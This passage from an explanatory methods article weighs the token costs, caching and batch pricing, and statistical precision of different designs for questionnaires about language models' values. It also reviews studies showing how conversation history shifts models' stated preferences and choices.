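- In a sequential questionnaire, turn k contains the shared prompt, k items and k − 1 earlier answers. The sum over all turns is nP + q × n(n + 1)/2 + a × n(n − 1)/2.

For 40 items with P = 400, q = 60 and a = 10, the totals are:

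| Design | Calculation | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 400 + 2,400 | 2,800 |
| Fresh contexts | 40 × 460 | 18,400 |
| Sequential questionnaire | 16,000 + 49,200 + 7,800 | 73,000 |

The sequential total grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Going from 40 items to 80 would multiply it by about 3.5, to 258,000 tokens, while the fresh total would double.

A single run of the battery gives one answer per item in one order, so balancing position and carryover effects requires several runs in different orders. Running the battery in 40 counterbalanced orders takes 112,000 tokens. Asking each item 40 times in a fresh context takes 736,000 tokens, 6.6 times as many, and 40 sequential runs take 2.92 million.

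That ratio depends on the length of the shared prompt. With a prompt of 100 tokens instead of 400, fresh calls would need only 2.6 times as many tokens as the battery. Researchers who simulate people often need long descriptions of each person, but a few sentences may be enough to ask a model for its own preferences, and in that case the battery saves fewer tokens.

### Measured tokens and hours

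Two studies of simulated survey respondents measured the resources each design used. Kreutner and colleagues counted the tokens for one simulated person answering 16 questions. They also timed Llama-3.3-70B on two H100 graphics processors while it answered as all 7,530 people, three times each.

| Design | Calls per person | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
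| Battery | 1 | 723 | 142 | 1 h 35 min |
| Fresh contexts | 16 | 4,288 | 288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential questionnaire | 16 | 8,216 | 288 | 9 h 29 min |

The formulas fit these counts only roughly. With answers of 18 tokens, the fresh and sequential totals imply items of about 15 tokens, which would make the battery about 490 tokens long. The battery's other 230 or so tokens are probably instructions for formatting 16 answers in one response.

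The battery used a sixteenth as many calls as the fresh contexts but took almost half as long. One reason is that the software, vLLM, processes many prompts at once, so sixteen short calls don't take sixteen times as long as one. It also reuses its work on text that prompts share, such as the description of a person. Generating text is slower than processing a prompt because the model produces its output one token at a time, and it produced about half as many tokens for the battery.

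The sequential design took 2.8 times as long as fresh contexts, even though both used the same number of calls and output tokens. Each turn has to wait for the previous answer, and long conversations take up more of the processors' memory, so fewer fit at once. Kreutner and colleagues don't say how much each factor contributed.

Li and colleagues grouped related questions into batches, which cut prompt tokens per question by 30.1% to 71.1%, or about 58% on average. The saving is smaller than in the 40-item example partly because each prompt includes separate references for each question, which are the person's real answers to other questions. Batching spreads the instructions and the person's profile over several questions but doesn't reduce the number of references. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the General Social Survey, the saving fell from 71.1% with one reference per question to 44.8% with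 three.

Request time per question fell by a factor of 3.3 to 14.0. Li and colleagues added up the duration of all requests, although up to 30 could run at once, so these factors don't measure how much sooner a study would finish. Their token and time figures exclude the preparation, in which GPT-5.5 summarised each question and another model converted the summaries into numbers for grouping.

Waiting time may matter little for a study of one model. A single-question request to DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 0.95 seconds on the World Values Survey. At that speed, with 30 requests running at once, the 1,600 fresh calls in the 40-item example would take less than a minute.

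Money matters more for simulated populations. Li and colleagues estimate that predicting every answer in the World Values Survey separately would take 14.06 billion input tokens and cost at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra at a third-party gateway's prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same job would cost about $147,000 before any discounts.

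### Paying less for repeated text

A model calculates a set of intermediate numbers for each token it reads, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with exactly the same text, the provider can store the numbers for that text and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. The provider charges for writing the prefix to the cache on the first request, then charges a much lower price for reading it on later requests.

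A fresh call that reads a cached prompt still has a fresh context, because the cache holds only the shared prompt, without any earlier items or answers. According to both OpenAI and Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, caching doesn't change how the model generates its response.

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 1.25 times the normal input price to write to the cache for the shortest period (30 minutes and five minutes, respectively). Reading from it costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models, 0.05 times on some of the newest, including Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1.

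The 400-token prompt in the example is too short to qualify. The minimum is 512 tokens for Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 for OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards. Both companies suggest lengthening a prompt that falls short. According to OpenAI's guide, this saves money when the original length is more than

M × (r + (w − r)/N)

Here M is the minimum length, r and w are the prices of reading and writing relative to normal input, and N is the number of requests. With OpenAI's minimum, a reading price of 0.1 and 40 requests, the threshold is about 132 tokens, so lengthening the 400-token prompt would save money. But the added text may change the answers, so a researcher who compares designs should use the same longer prompt in all of them.

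The next table gives the cost of 40 answers per item under the terms for Claude Opus 5.5, with the shared prompt lengthened to 512 tokens. It assumes that every possible cache read succeeds, and counts a token read at 0.05 times the normal price as 0.05 tokens.

| Design | No caching, 400-token prompt | With caching, 512-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Battery in 40 orders | 112,000 | 98,000 |
| 1,600 fresh calls | 736,000 | 138,000 |
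| Sequential questionnaire in 40 orders | 2,920,000 | 289,000 |

With caching, the shared prompt in the fresh calls is billed as the equivalent of 512 × (1.25 + 1,599 × 0.05), or about 41,600 tokens. The items add 1,600 × 60 = 96,000, for a total of about 137,600. At $4 per million input tokens, caching lowers the cost of the fresh calls from $2.94 to $0.55. It also reduces the ratio between fresh calls and the battery from 6.6 to 1.4, because the items now make up most of the billed input in both designs. For GPT-6 Astra, which has a higher minimum and a cache-read price of 0.1, the equivalent total is about 261,000 tokens.

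The sequential questionnaire saves the most from the discount on repeated text because each turn begins with all the text of the previous one. Even with repeated text at a twentieth of the usual price, it costs twice as much as the fresh calls because the model rereads a long conversation 40 times.

These savings are easy to miss. Anthropic notes that a cache entry becomes available only when the first response starts, so if a program sends all 40 fresh calls at once, none of them can read from the cache. The program also has to mark the end of the shared prompt as the point where the saved text should stop. If it marks the end of the item instead, every call with a new item is billed at the higher price for writing to the cache and reads nothing from it. OpenAI's automatic setting for newer models has this problem because it places the mark at the end of the latest message.

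Caching saves much less time than money when prompts are short. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports a test of 2,300 requests in which cached requests were 7% faster with 1,024-token prompts. With prompts of more than 150,000 tokens, the first token arrived 67% sooner.

Caching is less useful when a study simulates many people, because each person's description is a different prefix. A study of a model's own preferences can start every call with the same prompt.

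### Half price for slower answers

OpenAI's Batch API takes a file of requests, returns the results within 24 hours and charges half the normal price. The guide lists evaluations as one of its uses. Each request keeps its own context, so researchers can put 1,600 fresh calls in one file without turning them into a batched questionnaire. Anthropic and Google offer the same discount, according to documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs.

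A sequential questionnaire suits this service badly because the program can't send each question until it has the previous answer. A questionnaire of 40 items would need 40 files in succession, each of which might take up to a day. OpenAI's *Flex processing* suits that design better. It charges the same reduced rates but handles requests one by one, though responses are slower and capacity is sometimes unavailable. The caching discount applies on top of the reduced rates, so input for the fresh calls to GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.31 at half price with caching, instead of $7.36 at full price without it.

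### Reasoning can cost more than the prompt

Providers charge for reasoning as output, which costs five times as much as normal input for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A fresh call in the example has 460 input tokens, so 92 tokens of reasoning, a short paragraph, cost as much as the prompt.

Suppose Opus 5.5 writes 200 tokens of reasoning for each item. The 1,600 fresh calls then produce 320,000 reasoning tokens, which cost $6.40, compared with $0.55 for the cached input. If the model reasoned just as long about each item in a battery, the reasoning would cost the same. If it wrote only 2,000 tokens for the whole questionnaire, the reasoning for 40 batteries would cost $1.60, but reasoning less about each item might also change the answers.

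Li and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their savings may not apply to a model that reasons before it answers. A short pilot run of each design would show how much reasoning to expect.

A sequential questionnaire may also cost more because the program sends old reasoning back to the model. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default, and it counts as input even when it is read from the cache. With 200 tokens of reasoning per item, each earlier answer takes up 210 tokens instead of 10, and one uncached run of the 40-item example grows from 73,000 to 229,000 input tokens.

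### What a batched answer is worth

Answers in the same batch tend to resemble one another, so each additional answer may add less information than a separate call would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same batch. For an average over the whole questionnaire, dividing the number of answers by D gives the number of independent answers that would be equally precise.

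With the variances used earlier (0.2 for the offset that all answers in a run share and 0.6 for the noise), ρ is 0.25. For batteries of ten items, D is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, so 500 answers from 50 batteries carry as much information as about 154 independent ones. For batteries of 40, D is 10.75, and 1,600 answers from 40 batteries carry only as much as about 149.

This can reverse the ranking by cost. To estimate the questionnaire average as precisely as 1,600 fresh calls do, a researcher would need 430 batteries. They would use 1.2 million input tokens without caching, compared with 736,000 for the fresh calls. Smaller batches are a compromise:

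| Batch size | Input tokens per answer | Design effect | Tokens per independent answer's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 1.00 | 460 |
| 4 | 160 | 1.75 | 280 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.25 | 325 |
| 40 | 70 | 10.75 | 753 |

The cheapest batch size is √(P(1 − ρ)/(qρ)), which is about 4.5 questions here. With caching, the shared prompt costs so little that the cheapest batch size falls to about one question, so fresh calls give the most precise questionnaire average for the money.

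Not every estimate loses precision in a battery. The 40 answers to any one item come from separate batteries and are independent, so their average is as precise as it would be with fresh contexts and takes far fewer tokens. A comparison between two items is more precise in a battery, because the two answers share an offset that cancels out. With 40 answers to each item, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.6/40 = 0.030, compared with 2 × 0.8/40 = 0.040 in fresh contexts. A battery is therefore more precise for ranking values but less precise for measuring how high a model scores overall.

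The value of ρ has to come from the data, since it can differ between models and between batch sizes.

### Lost answers in long batteries

A model given a long list of questions may skip one or answer one twice. If a program reads the numbers in order, a missing answer to question 17 moves every later answer to the wrong question, and the results may still look plausible. Li and colleagues gave each question an identifier and required exactly one answer for each. Their program repeated failed or empty requests up to five times. Identifiers make gaps easy to detect, but they add output tokens.

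Longer batteries are more likely to be incomplete. If each answer independently has a 0.5% chance of being missing or unreadable, about 18% of 40-item batteries will have at least one gap. Repeating a whole battery uses 2,800 input tokens, compared with 460 for a fresh call. Discarding incomplete batteries can also bias the results. If a model tends to skip a sensitive item after certain answers, the remaining batteries will contain too few of those answers.

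### When every outcome meets every other

As the number of outcomes grows, choices between pairs require many more prompts than ratings do. With m outcomes there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of prompts. Forty outcomes form 780 pairs, so asking about each pair once in each order takes 1,560 prompts, almost as many as the 1,600 needed to rate every outcome 40 times in fresh contexts.

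The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million calls, which is why Mazeika and colleagues chose many of the pairs as they went along. If each outcome appears in only 20 pairs, 500 outcomes need 5,000 pairs, and the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of outcomes. The researcher then has to infer the missing choices from a model of the preferences, such as one that assigns each outcome a single utility.

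Putting many comparisons into one prompt would avoid repeating the instructions, but all 780 pairs at 60 tokens each would add up to 46,800 tokens of questions. Each outcome would appear in 39 pairs, so the model would often choose between outcomes it had already accepted or rejected in the same context.

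## Which design is closer to the way models are used?

A question asked in a fresh context resembles the first message of a new conversation, while one in a sequential questionnaire resembles a later turn, because the model answers with earlier text in its context. But few users ask a model dozens of value questions in a row. Whether this difference from ordinary use matters depends on how ordinary conversations and tasks affect a model's stated preferences.

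### The case against isolated questions

Sandhan and colleagues call a questionnaire that asks each item separately a "Disney World test", an artificial setting that leaves out the history that shapes a model's answers in real use. Their examples of real use include tutors, virtual assistants and social chatbots. A tutor that has spent an hour on algebra with a pupil has that conversation in its context when it answers the next question. If the conversation changes its preferences, its answers in fresh contexts may not accurately predict how it will behave at that point.

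This is a good reason to test models with a history, but it doesn't justify using a questionnaire as that history. In CAPE, the history before each item consists only of earlier personality items and the model's answers to them. Users don't ask a tutoring model to rate a hundred statements about itself before a lesson. A long run of such statements can also reveal to the model that it is being tested, whereas an algebra lesson wouldn't. A lesson might therefore not produce the shifts that Sandhan and colleagues measured, and it might produce different ones.

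Isolated questions are also common in real use. Every conversation has a first message, and many conversations end after one answer. A person may open a new chat to ask whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and a program may send each of a thousand documents in a separate call. A system prompt or stored memories may come before these requests, but a researcher can include the same ones in every fresh call.

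### Values after a chat about chess

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested whether the topic of an unrelated conversation affects a model's values. Each of 21 models talked to a second copy of itself, which played a human user. The opening message set the topic, which was grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three more messages, the researchers asked the model one item from the PVQ-40 value questionnaire. They asked each of the 40 items in a separate copy of the same conversation, so no answer could influence another.

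The researchers measured stability in two ways:

- Rank-order stability compares respondents. It is high if the characters who value tradition most after a chat about chess are also those who value it most after a poem.
- Ipsative stability compares the values of one respondent. It is high if a respondent's ten values come in the same order after both conversations.

Rank-order stability measures how well individuals keep their positions relative to one another, here as the average correlation between pairs of topics. It requires a population, so the models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.43 for the characters and 0.50 for the real people. For humans, Kovač and colleagues cite 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28. People's relative positions therefore changed less over those years than the simulated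 characters' positions did when the topic changed.

A study of a model's own preferences has only one respondent, so ipsative stability is the more useful measure. When the models had no assigned role, it was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen-72B, 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.18 for Qwen-7B. Sampling noise also lowers these correlations, so it may account for some of the instability. Comparing two conversations on the same topic would show how much. Ipsative stability compares only the order of the values, not their overall level.

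When Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct played Tolkien characters, the characters became more alike as the conversation went on. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, with little change after the 35th. Each character still kept a similar order of values from topic to topic. This ipsative stability stayed level throughout the conversation, both with and without a role.

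All these models date from 2023 and early 2024. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports little change in the values of assigned personas over repeated simulated conversations. But it compares a persona's first two conversations with its full history, which includes those two, so it may understate the change.

### Steady self-reports, changing behaviour

A model can keep giving the same questionnaire answers while its behaviour in the conversation changes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play people with strong, moderate or few signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In a control condition, the models had no assigned role. Over 18 turns, the models described a typical workday to a partner that asked only simple, neutral questions.

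At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model completed a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three language models that hadn't seen the role description rated the conversation so far on a matching form for observers. Both scales run from 0 to 36.

| Assigned role | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
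| Moderate signs | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Few signs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The steady self-reports in the first three rows may show only that the model could still read its role description. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the observer ratings may have fallen because the conversation moved away from topics where ADHD shows, or because the observers judge a longer text differently. Agreement between the three observers fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

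The last row, where the models had no role, is the most relevant to a model's own answers. The models gave themselves about 15 points, while observers saw almost no signs of ADHD in the models' writing. The task is odd for a model without a role, since it has to invent a workday. Still, the gap shows that a self-report can be stable but disagree with the behaviour it is supposed to describe.

### Models' own answers after debates, reading and coding

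In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models without personas. They asked a model for its position, gave it a long task and asked again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a question about safety for ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers, or researched them on the web, before answering political questions. The researchers also tested whether the model's choices in related tasks changed, such as which tool it picked when each tool implied a position.

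These are the percentages of stated positions and choices that changed, for the four models that did all three tasks:

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: choice | Reading: stated | Reading: choice | Research: stated | Research: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
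| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

Some answers would change by chance. A model that picks one side in 80% of fresh calls will give different answers in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs of calls. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political positions after research, so chance probably doesn't explain the 13.5% that changed after reading. Chance could play a larger part in the debates, which used other questions. Each debate was also about the question the model then had to answer, so the results show how much persuasion can change a model's answers, not how much an ordinary history does.

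In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 long, real sessions in which people had worked with coding agents. They copied a session up to some point, added one question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", recorded the answer and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched the style of a cautious, impersonal assistant. A model might deny having preferences after the filler but choose Python after the real session.

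With one session as the history, the score was at least 0.30 points lower than after filler in 17 of 23 models. It was 0.83 points lower for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost unchanged for Claude Opus 4.1. In an extension from September 2026, the drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6. The drop appeared within the first tenth of the sessions and didn't grow afterwards. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the kind of history seems to matter more than its details.

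The size of the effect is much less certain. Across all 57 sessions, the average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points, and when five models did the scoring, they disagreed even about its direction. Also, most of the 23 models were continuing a session that Claude had written, not one of their own.

The score mainly measures whether a model states a preference, not which one. This still matters for a questionnaire, because a history can lead a model to answer an item it would otherwise refuse. The models that Shao and colleagues tested in fresh contexts gave no valid answer to some items. If a history made them answer those items, their average scores could change even if their other answers stayed the same.

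None of these studies put a full value questionnaire to a current model, without a role, after a representative sample of real histories.

### A separate branch for every item

A third design gives the model a realistic history but asks each item separately. The researcher collects conversations and task records from the setting of interest, cuts each at a point where the user would speak next, and makes one copy for each item. The researcher then adds the item to its copy and discards the copy after the model answers. Kovač and colleagues did this with simulated conversations, and Ding and colleagues did it with real sessions.

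The answer to the third of the four example items has probability P(a₃ | s, h, q₃), where h is the history. In a sequential questionnaire, the first two items and their answers would replace h. Asking each of the four items separately after each of the 50 histories gives 200 branches, and the 50 answers to any one item all come from different histories. Each branch requires resending its history, though caching lowers the price.

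Real conversations contain the replies of whichever model took part in them. If a researcher replaces those replies with new ones from the model under test, the user's later messages may no longer fit. If the researcher keeps the original replies, the test measures how the model continues another model's conversation. A simulated user can respond to the new replies but may not behave like a real user.

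A preference question is still unusual in the middle of a task. Ding and colleagues introduced each question with a sentence asking the model to set the coding aside. Researchers should include the same sentence in the fresh calls so that they don't mistake its effect for that of the history. The study also used filler of the same length as the history, which helps to separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length.

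### Repeated questions that leave no trace

Researchers sometimes want to ask the same question at several points in one conversation. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did this in *BayesBench* to study how seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, update their beliefs as evidence arrives. The models were judging facts and other people's conduct, not reporting their own preferences.

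One test gave a model the details of a social conflict piece by piece. The conflict came from a Reddit post whose author had asked whether they were in the wrong. After each piece, the program added a multiple-choice question to the conversation and read the probability of each answer. It then removed the question and answer before continuing, so the model couldn't see its earlier verdicts when asked again. The program also rotated the answer labels and averaged the results.

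Another of their tests kept the model's earlier answers in the conversation. The model had to work out what type of film viewer a user was, and after each new rating the program added the model's latest guess as its reply. Later guesses could therefore depend on earlier ones as well as on the ratings. A preference study that records answers this way would bring back the carryover that branching avoids.

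Samanta and colleagues also showed models the same coin-flip results either all in one prompt or one per turn, and had them estimate the chance of heads. The estimates differed clearly between the two formats in the smaller models, and less in the larger ones. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per turn, 15.3 with ten, and 18.2 with all 100 in one message.

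For the Reddit posts, one version gave the model the plain facts with neutral acknowledgements between them. In the other, a simulated version of the post's author told the story and the model replied as an adviser. The conversation made the models less likely to blame the author, especially early on. By the end, it had raised the error when Reddit users had blamed the author and lowered it when they hadn't, so the average error barely changed for most models. A summary of a conversation may therefore be a poor substitute for the conversation. The comparison can't separate the effects of the author's wording and the model's own sympathetic replies, because both changed together.

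### Reporting a distribution over histories

With branching, each item has a distribution of averages, one for each history. Suppose item A (truth matters more than feelings) averages 4.2 in fresh contexts and 3.7 over 50 histories, with ten answers after each history. The 50 averages have a variance of 0.15, and answers after the same history have a variance of 0.6. Sampling noise accounts for 0.6/10 = 0.06 of the 0.15. The remaining 0.09 comes from real differences between histories, which therefore have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the distribution is roughly normal, the model's underlying average lies between 3.1 and 4.3 after about 95% of histories.

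That range is as important as the average. A model that averages 3.7 after every history has the same overall score as one that averages 4.3 after half of them and 3.1 after the rest, but users of the second would get quite different answers depending on what they had been doing.

For the same number of calls, using more histories improves the estimate more than collecting more answers from each. With 50 histories and ten answers each, the standard error of the overall average is √(0.15/50) = 0.055. With 100 histories and five answers each, it is √((0.09 + 0.12)/100) = 0.046.

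The overall average also depends on how often each kind of history occurs in use. If 40% of requests open a new conversation, item A averages 0.4 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 3.7 = 3.9. If 80% do, it averages 4.1. These shares differ between applications and change over time, so it helps to report the fresh average and the average for each kind of history separately. Readers can then apply their own weights. For a ranking of values, the share of histories where A outscores C is more informative than the difference between their overall averages.

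Researchers should also report results for early and late turns separately. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that the values models express can change between the first and last turn even without steering. When the researchers did steer a model, the intended value sometimes prevailed on average only because the model expressed it strongly at the start. In one such case, the value had faded well before the end in two of three models.

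### Ratings and choices

A distribution of ratings can't show whether a model acts on the values it states. To test that, a researcher can add another branch to each history, with a task in which the value matters. For item A, a user might ask for help with feedback on a friend's weak manuscript. If the ratings reflect a preference that also guides behaviour, the model should write gentler feedback after the histories that lower its rating of truth. The rating and the task need separate branches so that neither affects the other.

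The existing comparisons give mixed results. Geng and colleagues found that 24.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions changed after a debate, compared with 40.0% of its choices. If each position corresponds to one choice, at least 15% of the choices changed without a change in the stated position. Even similar percentages wouldn't prove that positions and choices change together, since the changes could be on different questions. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, their stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while their choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

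Kovač and colleagues had their simulated Tolkien characters decide how many coins to give a beggar. In the most stable models, characters who rated benevolence higher tended to give more, but the correlation stayed below 0.3. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short answers and those in longer ones, so a rating from 1 to 5 may not predict the advice a model writes after the same conversation history.
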